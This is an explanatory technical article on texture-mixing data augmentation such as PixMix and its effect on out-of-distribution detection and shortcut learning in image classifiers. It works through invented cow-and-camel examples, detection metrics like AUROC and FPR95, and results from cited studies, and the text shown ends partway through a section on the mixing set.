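# Data augmentation for out-of-distribution detection and robustness to shortcut features

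## Shortcut features, unfamiliar inputs and data augmentation

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Data augmentation alters those examples during training so that the network trains on more varied pictures than the original collection contains. Texture mixing, one family of augmentations, blends or restyles each training picture with images unrelated to its class, such as fractals, paintings or feature visualizations (synthetic pictures that strongly activate one unit inside a network). Researchers have tried it against two weaknesses: classifiers often recognise objects by incidental cues such as the background, and they often give confident answers about pictures that show none of their classes. Spotting such unfamiliar pictures is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

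### From pixels to probabilities

Take an invented classifier with three classes: cow, camel and ship. Nearly all its training photographs show cows on grass, camels on sand and ships at sea. The network reads a picture as a grid of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and ends with one number per class. These raw class scores are the logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

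$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a photograph of a cow on grass produces logits of 6 for cow, 2 for camel and 1 for ship. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 413.5, so the probability assigned to cow is 403.4 / 413.5, or about 0.98.

The exponential in the softmax turns a modest lead in the logits into a probability close to one. Because the probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, the classifier cannot output "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

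Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its layers, using one small batch of pictures at a time. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. For the cow above, the loss is 0.02. If the network had given cow a probability of only 0.30, the loss would be 1.20. The loss depends only on this probability, regardless of which cue in the picture the network used.

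Data augmentation alters pictures during training but not at test time. Each time a picture comes up, the training program applies a random alteration before passing it to the network. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the baseline in *PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) is a random crop followed by a random left-right flip. Flipping a picture of a cow doesn't change its class, so the label stays the same. Other methods alter the picture more. Cutout blanks out a patch, Mixup averages two training pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one training picture into another and splits the label in proportion. Texture mixing also combines pictures at this stage, but it takes the second one from a mixing set, a separate collection of images unrelated to the classes.

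### Cows, beaches and empty meadows

In the invented training set, grass predicts "cow" almost perfectly, so a network that only detects grass labels most of the cows correctly. Grass is a shortcut feature, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes an object belong to that class.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test pictures from the same source as the training data but fails on pictures that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of its picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the positions changed. It could also have solved the original task by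 shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Position, shape and pixel count all give the right answers under the original layout, so a test set with that layout cannot show which rule the network learned. The same problem occurs in real photographs, where a network may miss a cow on a beach or label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

Texture is a harder case than grass because a cow's hide is part of the cow. Geirhos and colleagues call texture an important attribute that networks tend to equate with the whole object, so they classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

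The cow on the beach is an example of covariate shift, where the class is known but the image looks different, so the classifier should still label it "cow". The empty meadow shows none of the three classes, which makes it a semantic shift, a change in what the picture contains. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a model should make no prediction when the class is new.

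A later survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), defines covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, that leaves $P(Y|X)$, the link from input to label, unchanged. For example, sand is rare in the cow photographs, but a cow on sand still has the label "cow". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. For a system trained without bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift, familiar objects at night are a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both.

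Robustness and detection researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. Robustness researchers also apply it to blurred or redrawn pictures of known classes. Detection researchers mostly reserve "OOD input" for an input that belongs to none of the training classes, which is the sense used here.

Invented logits show how relying on grass could cause errors. If the logits for the cow on the beach are 1.0 for cow, 1.4 for camel and 0.9 for ship, softmax gives camel the highest probability, 0.44, so the classifier mislabels the cow with low confidence. If the logits for the empty meadow are 5.0, 1.5 and 0.8, cow gets a probability of 0.96, even though the image contains no cow.

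### Accepting and rejecting

An OOD detector adds one decision to the classifier. It computes a score $S(x)$ for how familiar the input $x$ is and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \text{otherwise reject } x$$

An accepted picture keeps its predicted class, while a rejected one might go to a person. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute the score from a trained network without retraining it. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors in *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

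The simplest post-hoc score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the class the classifier picks, which is 0.98 for the cow on grass, 0.44 for the cow on the beach and 0.96 for the meadow. *Igeood* (2022) lists as a limitation that softmax outputs usually put most of the probability on one class. MSP can still work as a detector, because detection needs only a good ranking of inputs. The digit classifier that gave noise 91% gave real digits higher probabilities, and MSP separated the two fairly well.

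### Measuring a detector by hand

The table uses ten invented pictures to show how researchers evaluate a detector. Five come from the known classes and look like the training data, and the other five are out-of-distribution (OOD). The table sorts all ten by maximum softmax probability (MSP) and, for each OOD picture, counts the known-class pictures that score higher.

| Picture | Status | MSP | Familiar pictures scoring higher |
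|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea | familiar | 0.99 | |
| Cow on grass | familiar | 0.98 | |
| Empty meadow | OOD | 0.96 | 2 |
| Camel on sand | familiar | 0.94 | |
| Camel caravan | familiar | 0.90 | |
| Sheep on a hillside | OOD | 0.71 | 4 |
| Cow half hidden in tall grass | familiar | 0.62 | |
| Lighthouse | OOD | 0.55 | 5 |
| Bicycle | OOD | 0.48 | 5 |
| Page of handwriting | OOD | 0.40 | 5 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet detection tests, counts a tie as half. For example, five familiar and five OOD pictures make 25 pairs. If the five familiar pictures score higher than 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5 of the OOD pictures, the familiar picture scores higher in 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. Guessing would give 50%,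 and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. Accepting four of the five familiar pictures would reach only 80%, so the threshold must drop to 0.62, the score of the half-hidden cow, to accept all five. That threshold also accepts two of the five OOD pictures, the meadow and the sheep, so the FPR95 is 40%.

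Papers differ in which group they count as "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the convention just described. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, also treats OOD as positive. Under this second convention, the detector in the ten-picture example would have to catch the meadow, which scores 0.96, and would therefore also reject the camel on sand, the caravan and the half-hidden cow. Those are three of the five familiar pictures, so FPR95 would be 60%. The first convention gives 40% from the same scores, so two published FPR95 figures may not be comparable. AUROC is 84% under either convention.

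The choice of OOD pictures matters as much as the formula. A picture of sheep on a hillside is near-OOD, meaning it is hard to tell from the training data, while a page of handwriting is far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues sort OOD test sets into these groups by content for the small CIFAR image collections. ImageNet's thousand classes make that ambiguous, so for ImageNet they sort by how well detectors performed.

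Adding the cow on the beach, which scores 0.44, as a sixth familiar picture lowers the AUROC to 73%. The cow outscores only the page of handwriting, so the familiar picture now has the higher score in 22 of 30 pairs. Accepting at least 95% of six pictures means accepting all six, so the threshold must drop to 0.44. The detector then accepts every OOD picture except the handwriting, which doubles FPR95 to 80%. The classifier and the detector haven't changed, and the results are worse only because the test now counts a cow on a new background as a familiar picture.

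### One training procedure, two demands

Users want a classifier to ignore changes in appearance but still notice new classes. Augmentation directly helps with the first goal because it trains the network to give the same answer when an image's appearance changes. It is much less clear that it helps with the second. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues concede that consistent predictions on shifted inputs seem at odds with detecting those inputs, and they cite earlier work in which common augmentations improved accuracy on corrupted images but weakened detection.

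*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that existing detectors, though meant to detect semantic shift (new classes), rely mostly on covariate shift (changes in appearance). This works well when the OOD test images look nothing like the training data, but such a detector may also reject a known class in an unfamiliar setting, such as a cow on a beach. Full-spectrum detection is a stricter test that requires detectors to accept known classes even when their appearance has shifted, while still rejecting new ones.

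The two demands need not conflict. If the network in the example stopped relying on grass, the beach cow's score could rise and the meadow's could fall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of change may explain the detection gains they saw with several augmentations, but they don't test it in isolation. Augmentation could also make detection worse, because a network that has learned to answer "cow" confidently when a fractal covers half the animal may become confident about strange pictures in general. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues raise a similar concern, but report that anomalies became easier to distinguish in their experiments.

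### A short chronology of texture mixing

This line of work began in November 2018 with Stylized-ImageNet. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. They then tested networks on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. A network trained on the repainted pictures based 81% of its decisions on shape, up from 22% with training on the original pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the diagnosis of texture bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, where they removed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two in conflict. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed texture away, but only 28% when shuffled patches broke up local shape. If they are right, stylized training must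 improve robustness for some reason other than reducing texture bias.

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, December 2019) blends several altered copies of the same picture and penalises the network when its predictions differ across them. It does not mix in unrelated pictures, so it is more a forerunner of texture mixing than an example of it. *PixMix* (December 2021) mixes fractals and feature visualizations into training pictures and keeps the original label.

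Most later work varies the PixMix method. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *IPMix*, blended fractals into single patches as well as whole pictures. *MoireDB* (2025) replaced the downloaded fractal art and feature visualizations with moiré patterns generated from formulas. *S²-FracMix* (June 2026) confined the fractals to selected patches. *InstructMixup* (July 2026) describes another variant, DiffuseMix, which lays a fractal over a blend of the original picture and an AI-generated one. *InstructMixup* also criticizes the earlier fractal methods for applying their patterns across the whole picture regardless of its content.

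## Establishing that a model relies on a shortcut, and what that does to detection

Texture mixing can help a detector by weakening shortcut features only if shortcut features cause some of the detector's mistakes. The case that they do has four steps:

1. In the training data, a cue such as grass predicts the label.
2. The network gives that cue a large weight.
3. An OOD input that carries the cue therefore gets a high confidence score.
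4. Training that breaks the link between cue and label reduces the weight, so the score of such inputs falls.

Each step needs its own assumption. We can check whether grass predicts "cow" in the training set by labelling the backgrounds and counting. But even if grass predicts the label perfectly, the network may not use it, because the cow's outline predicts the label too. We must therefore also assume that the network relies more on grass than on the outline. Expecting high confidence on an empty meadow requires assuming that nothing else in the picture counts against "cow", and that the detector's score rises with the class probabilities, as the MSP score does. The last step assumes that the network doesn't replace grass with another shortcut, such as a fence, that also appears in the same OOD inputs.

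Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 review of shortcut learning describes a medical case that shows the first two steps. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions. The review adds that larger datasets rarely remove such cues.

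### A two-class model

The argument is easy to work through with two classes, cow and camel. Let "object" be 1 for a cow, −1 for a camel and 0 for no animal, and let "background" be 1 for grass, −1 for sand and 0 for anything else. With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a single number $z$ is enough:

$$P(\text{cow}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \text{object} + 3 \times \text{background}$$

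A cow on grass has $z = 4$ and a probability of 0.98, while a meadow with no cow has $z = 3$ and a probability of 0.95. Swapping the weights, so that $z = 3 \times \text{object} + \text{background}$, leaves the cow on grass at 0.98 and lowers the meadow to 0.73.

| Picture | Object | Background | Background weighted 3 | Object weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | cow, 0.98 | cow, 0.98 |
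| Cow on sand | 1 | −1 | camel, 0.88 | cow, 0.88 |
| Empty meadow | 0 | 1 | cow, 0.95 | cow, 0.73 |
| Page of handwriting | 0 | 0 | tie, 0.50 | tie, 0.50 |

This table shows why an OOD input that contains the shortcut is the decisive test. Cows on grass do not distinguish the two models, and neither does the page of handwriting, which gets 0.50 from both. The model that relies on the shortcut mislabels the cow on sand, but both models give that image a confidence of 0.88, so a detector based on MSP would treat it the same way for both. Only the meadow gets a different detection score from each model. A benchmark made up entirely of far-OOD pictures could therefore show no change even after the model stops relying on the shortcut.

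Such inputs also matter most in practice. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath point out that anomalies usually appear in the same settings as familiar inputs. For example, a manufacturer wants to catch defective products on the factory floor and has little interest in flagging working products photographed somewhere new.

In the table, the cow on grass still outscores the meadow under both sets of weights, so a well-placed threshold could separate them. But when the amount of grass varies between pictures, the scores can overlap. Suppose three cow pictures have grass amounts of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and three empty meadows have the same amounts. With the heavy background weight, the cows get $z$ values of 2.5, 4 and 5.5 and the meadows get 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The cow scores higher in six of the nine cow-meadow pairs, so the AUROC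 is 67%. With the heavy object weight, the cows get 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the meadows get 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the AUROC is 100%.

Training might also cut the background weight from 3 to 1 and leave the object weight at 1. The AUROC would then be 94%, but the probability for the typical cow on grass would drop to 0.88. Detection can therefore improve without the network getting any better at recognising cows.

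Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove a general version of this result. They model the object features and the background features as Gaussian variables whose means depend on the class. If the two classes are equally common and the OOD object resembles neither of them, the probability depends only on the amount of the cue, $s$, and its weight, $w$:

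$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-ws}}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The second equation gives the amount of cue needed to produce a given confidence $c$. With a background weight of 3, a confidence of 0.99 requires 1.53 units of grass, and with a weight of 1 it requires 4.6. Lowering the weight makes confident mistakes rarer because they need a stronger cue, but they remain possible at any weight above zero.

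### Why a network settles on the simplest cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly training favours simple features. They built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly, and ranked them by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes. One feature in their synthetic data is linear, with high values for one class and low values for the other, so it needs one piece. The other 49 alternate between the classes in five bands and need four pieces each.

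An image version stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Images in one class show a 0 above a car, and images in the other show a 1 above a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. To find out which half the network used, Shah and colleagues replaced the digits with digits drawn at random from other examples and kept the vehicles. Performance fell to chance. When they randomised the vehicles instead, performance did not change. The networks trained on the synthetic data likewise relied on the one linear feature and ignored the other 49.

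The networks still relied on the simple linear feature alone when it was less predictive than the banded features. In a noisy variant, a tenth of the examples fall in a middle band where the linear feature carries no information, which caps its accuracy at 95%, while the banded features still allow 100%.

More worrying for detection, Shah and colleagues found that a network stays highly confident even when several complex features contradict the simple one. A network that recognizes cows by the meadow behind them would be just as confident about an empty meadow, because it doesn't use the cow itself. Neither ensembles (several networks that vote) nor adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) removed the bias toward the simple feature.

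These datasets are much cleaner than photographs, where grass and cow don't come in separate blocks and nobody can count the pieces in a boundary. Shah and colleagues present the extension to natural data as a conjecture. Which features are simple also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location as its shortcut in the stars-and-moons example, because it applies the same filters at every position. Simplicity bias is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but whether a particular network uses it has to be tested.

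### Setting texture against shape

A 2018 texture study by Geirhos and colleagues provides some direct evidence that small surface details predict ImageNet labels. It describes a network that could only use patches nine pixels square, too small to show most outlines. The network's top five guesses included the correct class for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network without that restriction.

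For their conflict test of ordinary networks, they used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They applied it to 16 everyday categories, with the texture chosen at random, and produced 1,280 pictures. The source pictures were all ones that the four tested networks classified correctly, so each cue worked on its own. Human observers saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

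$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People scored 95.9%. Before any stylized training, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial share of the pictures were hard for people and networks alike. Leaving these answers out can make a method look better than it is. Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, trained a ResNet-50 on ten of the categories. On 450 of the conflict pictures, it gave the shape answer 19.1% of the time and the texture answer 55.1%, a shape bias of about 26%. Their modified network, trained with a penalty on texture information, gave 29.8% and 29.7%, a shape bias of about 50%. But the answers that matched neither cue also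 rose, from 26% to 40%, which accounts for more than half of the drop in texture answers.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to the conflict test on several grounds. The repainted textures still contain colour and fragments of outline, so a "texture" answer may come from local shape. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, so the texture covers far more area than the object's shape. The human observers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. More generally, a conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two disagree, but the network may still need the other cue.

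Their own test suppresses one cue at a time. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same pictures, this time with written category names. Shuffling the squares of a 3 × 3 grid disrupts global shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape. A bilateral filter reduces texture by smoothing surfaces while mostly keeping edges, and converting the pictures to greyscale removes colour.

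| Cue suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

The figures show the share of accuracy on unaltered pictures that each model retains. Local shape matters most in all three columns, and a modern training recipe more than doubles the share that the same architecture retains without local shape. Heavy reliance on one kind of cue therefore seems to be more a product of training than a fixed property of convolutional networks.

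However, the comparison is uneven because the alterations suppressed shape more than texture. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained, on a scale where the original picture scores 1. In the pictures that ResNet-50 classified, the bilateral filter left texture at 0.52, about half its original level, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left shape at 0.18. They concede that suppression is never complete, and that shuffling adds block edges that could themselves confuse a network. Their experiment weakens the claim that networks depend mainly on texture, but it doesn't show that texture is unimportant.

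Both tests can also be right about the same network. The two-class model with the heavy background weight classifies a cow on sand as "camel", so a conflict test would show a strong background bias. With the background removed, $z = 1$ and the model still classifies the image as "cow" with a probability of 0.73. A suppression test would therefore show no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the background hardly matters. Neither test shows that the empty meadow scores 0.95.

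The features a classifier relies on also vary with the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on other datasets, medical classifiers depended more on colour, and classifiers of aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A diagnosis made on ImageNet may therefore not apply to medical, aerial or satellite images.

### Landscapes without birds

Ming and colleagues measured how a shortcut affects detection by varying the shortcut's strength. They used Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset that shows waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. The correlation $r$ is the share of waterbirds shown on water, which equals the share of landbirds shown on land. At $r = 0.5$ the background carries no information about the type of bird, and at $r = 0.9$ it matches the type in 90% of images.

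Their "spurious OOD" inputs are photographs of water and land with no birds, like the empty meadow. They compared these with three ordinary OOD sets: iSUN and LSUN (various scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). The detector used the energy score, a familiarity score computed from all the logits. The first four rows below give FPR95, which here is the share of OOD inputs accepted.

| Test | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
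|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| SVHN | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |
| Clean accuracy | 96.9% | 96.6% | 94.7% |

Detection gets worse as the correlation grows, while clean accuracy drops by only about two points. The classifier's labels are further evidence that the background is the cause. It labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird".

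Two results in the table don't fit the shortcut argument so neatly. The detector already accepts 60% of the empty landscapes at $r = 0.5$, where the background predicts nothing, so much of the difficulty must have another source. A landscape without a bird closely resembles the training pictures, whatever the network has learned about the background. The correlation adds only about 14 points, and the results varied between the four training runs with a standard deviation of about 12. The acceptance rate rose more on the ordinary OOD sets, from an average of 19% to 51%, although they contain neither birds nor the training backgrounds. A strong correlation evidently damages detection in some more general way as well.

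The answer is clearer on ColorMNIST, a simpler dataset whose classes are the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds. Two of the four colours are tied to each digit, and the spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same colours. The detector accepted 5.4% of these inputs as in-distribution when colour carried no information about the digit, and 30.5% when 90% of the training digits had one of the colours tied to them. Clean accuracy was above 99.9% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference.

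The third experiment used photographs of faces. The classifier was trained to distinguish grey hair from other hair, on a training set where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. The OOD inputs were photographs of bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. The classifier labelled 86.5% of these photographs "grey hair", and the detector accepted 71.3% of the photographs as in-distribution, compared with 6% to 19% for the ordinary OOD sets.

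### Breaking the link between background and label

If the correlation causes the errors, training without it should reduce them. Ming and colleagues tried five training methods meant to produce classifiers that work across environments, which in this case are backgrounds. On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, the best method lowered the FPR95 for empty landscapes from 74.2% to 70.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

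Zhang and Ranganath argue that these methods failed because they never removed the correlation between background and bird type. The best of the five minimises the loss on whichever group of pictures has the highest loss. But if the pictures are grouped only by background, "water" or "land", each group keeps its skewed mix of birds, and "waterbird" remains a good guess within the water group.

They used reweighting instead. Each training picture with label $y$ and background $b$ gets the weight

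$$\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid b)}$$

Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and $r = 0.9$. Of 100 waterbirds, the 90 on water each get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the 10 on land each get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each group then has a total weight of 50, and the background no longer predicts the bird. Reweighting doesn't change the pictures, so it is a cleaner test of the argument than an augmentation that also changes them.

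On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, reweighting raised the AUROC for empty landscapes from 82.1% to 86.9% with the energy score. With MSP, it also improved detection on versions of the digit and face tasks and did not worsen it on ordinary OOD inputs. Breaking the link therefore helps, as expected, but the gain is moderate. The remaining errors are consistent with Ming and colleagues' results, in which the detector accepted 60% of landscapes even with no correlation.

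Reweighting requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Zhang and Ranganath got comparable results on Waterbirds without background labels by using the outer border of each picture as a stand-in for the background. That works only if the user already suspects the background and the pictures have the object in the middle. Texture is harder to isolate this way.

Zhang and Ranganath found a different pattern in detectors that use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes before the logits. These detectors often performed poorly on shared-background inputs, but their performance changed little as the correlation grew. They attribute this to the features encoding the background whether or not it helps predict the label. Reweighting alone wasn't enough for these detectors, so they also penalized features that reveal the background. This generally helped, though the results on the digits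 and on the most strongly correlated face data were inconclusive.

### When the shortcut outscores the real object

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) changes the detector but not the network. Its method, SPROD, represents each class by prototypes, which are averages of the feature vectors of the class's training images, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest prototype.

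A single prototype for "cow", computed as an average, would sit close to the many cows on grass and far from the few on sand. SPROD therefore splits the class, without requiring anyone to identify the shortcut. It classifies the training pictures by their nearest prototype and gives cows misclassified as camels a prototype of their own, on the assumption that they share a shortcut with camels. It then reassigns each cow to the nearest cow prototype and recomputes the averages.

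SPROD was compared with 11 existing post-hoc detectors on five tests whose OOD inputs share shortcuts with the training data. Of the 11, KNN did best on average. It measures an input's distance to the nearest training images in feature space. The table gives AUROC.

| Test | MSP | KNN | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 46.0% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| UrbanCars | 38.5% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
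| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 83.1% | 77.4% | 85.3% |

MSP falls below 50% on two of the tests, which means that OOD inputs usually scored higher than familiar ones. In UrbanCars, the classes are urban and country cars, and both the background and a second object are correlated with the class. The OOD inputs contain one or both of these cues but no car, so a model that relies on the cues can score them highly. The two-class model produces the same reversal, giving the empty meadow 0.95 and the real cow on sand 0.88.

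The weak results for MSP are partly due to softmax. When Zohrabi and colleagues kept SPROD's prototypes but passed the distances through softmax, detection became much worse on the two-class tests. Softmax only compares the classes with each other, so an image of a meadow that is far from both the cow and camel prototypes is still confidently classified as a cow if it is somewhat nearer to the cow prototype. A different score can therefore remove some errors on inputs that contain the shortcut, even if the network relies on the shortcut as much as before.

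Spurious ImageNet is the closest of the five to ordinary use. It consists of real photographs that contain a misleading cue, such as a bird feeder or graffiti, without the object the cue suggests. MSP reached 83.1% on it, even though its compilers selected pictures that classifiers consistently get wrong. The worst failures come from two-class datasets with very strong correlations and probably overstate the effect of a shortcut on a classifier with many classes. The problem is still serious at a fixed threshold, where MSP accepted 74% of the Spurious ImageNet pictures.

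### Unknown shapes in familiar textures

Most of this evidence concerns backgrounds, whereas texture mixing targets texture. For texture, the closest equivalent of the empty meadow is an unknown object with a familiar surface. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues tested 300 such pictures, each combining the texture of one of the ten training classes with the shape of a category outside them, such as a dog or a truck.

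The ordinary ResNet-50 chose the texture's category for 70.3% of the pictures, compared with 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Adding the texture penalty reduced this to 56.7%, and the full method, which also compares parts of the picture with learned prototypes, reduced it to 40.5%. The pictures come from the 2018 conflict test, so Burgert and colleagues' objection applies here too: some of the 70.3% may be due to colour or fragments of outline. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues report only which class the network chose, not its confidence. A network can choose "cat" for a cat-textured truck with confidence low enough for a detector to reject the picture, so these figures show that the familiar surface influences the network's choice but don't measure its effect on detection.

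## Choosing the pictures and mixing them in

PixMix consists of a collection of pictures and a procedure for mixing them into the training photographs. The results from Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the procedure accounts for most of the improvement, at least for detection, although their paper emphasizes the pictures.

### One photograph through PixMix

Suppose the training photograph shows a cow on grass. PixMix handles it in five steps:

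1. With a probability of one half, apply a standard augmentation, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Draw a number of mixing rounds at random, from zero up to a maximum $k$, which is 4 in the main experiments.
3. In each round, choose a partner picture. Half the time it is a freshly augmented copy of the same cow photograph, and half the time it comes from the mixing set.
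4. Blend the partner into the current picture, either additively or multiplicatively, with random weights.
5. Train the network on the result with the original label, "cow".

With $k = 4$ the average is two rounds. One photograph in ten gets neither a mixing round nor a standard augmentation. The probability that no round uses the mixing set is

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{16}\right) \approx 0.39$$

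so about 61% of the training pictures contain some trace of a fractal or feature visualization.

The paper gives the blending step only in outline. The exact formulas appear in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.pixmix*, a module of a Python library for OOD detection that takes much of its code from the PixMix release. Let $x$ be the value of one pixel in the current picture and $m$ the value of the same pixel in the partner, both between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The two operations are

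$$\text{additive: } \frac{a(2x-1)+b(2m-1)+1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{multiplicative: } \frac{(2x)^a\,(2m)^b}{2}$$

Each round draws new weights, $a$ for the current picture and $b$ for the partner. A coin toss decides between two cases:

$$a \sim \text{Beta}(\beta,1),\;\; b \sim \text{Beta}(1,\beta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a = 1+\text{Beta}(1,\beta),\;\; b = -\text{Beta}(1,\beta)$$

A Beta distribution produces random numbers between 0 and 1. Draws from Beta(β, 1) average β/(β + 1) and draws from Beta(1, β) average 1/(β + 1), so a higher β means weaker mixing. With β = 3, the setting for the small CIFAR pictures, the average weights are 0.75 and 0.25 in the first case and 1.25 and −0.25 in the second.

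If a pixel of the cow is fairly light, $x = 0.6$, and a pixel of the fractal is dark, $m = 0.2$, the additive operation rescales them to 0.2 and −0.6. With the first pair of average weights, their weighted sum is $0.75 \times 0.2 - 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0$, which converts back to 0.50. The multiplicative operation gives $1.2^{0.75} \times 0.4^{0.25} \approx 0.91$, which is then halved to 0.46.

| Weights | Additive | Multiplicative |
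|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.25$ | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| $a = 1.25$, $b = -0.25$ | 0.70 | 0.79 |

With the negative weight, the dark fractal pixel makes the cow lighter, as if the fractal were a photographic negative. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "conic combinations", which excludes negative weights, so a programmer working from the paper alone would miss half the cases.

Ahmad, Morle and Rahimi (2025) point out in *LayerMix* that the two weights add up to 1 on average. The partner's weight also averages zero across the two cases. In additive mixing, the fractal therefore acts like patterned noise, leaving each pixel's average value unchanged over many passes, apart from the effect of clipping values to between 0 and 1.

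The multiplicative operation is harsher where the partner is black. At the average weights, it turns the pixel black in the first case and white in the second, whatever the photograph showed there (unless that was black too). Repeated rounds can also remove most of the photograph. The code picks one picture from the mixing set per photograph and reuses it in every round. If four additive rounds all blended in the same fractal at the first pair of weights, only $0.75^4$, or 32%, of the cow photograph would remain. That sequence is rare, but the resulting image would still be labeled "cow".

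### Structure against noise

The default mixing set contains 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations. The fractals are colour artworks that Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded from hand-curated collections on the art-sharing site DeviantArt. The feature visualizations come from OpenAI Microscope, an online library of such images, and show units in the early layers of several convolutional networks.

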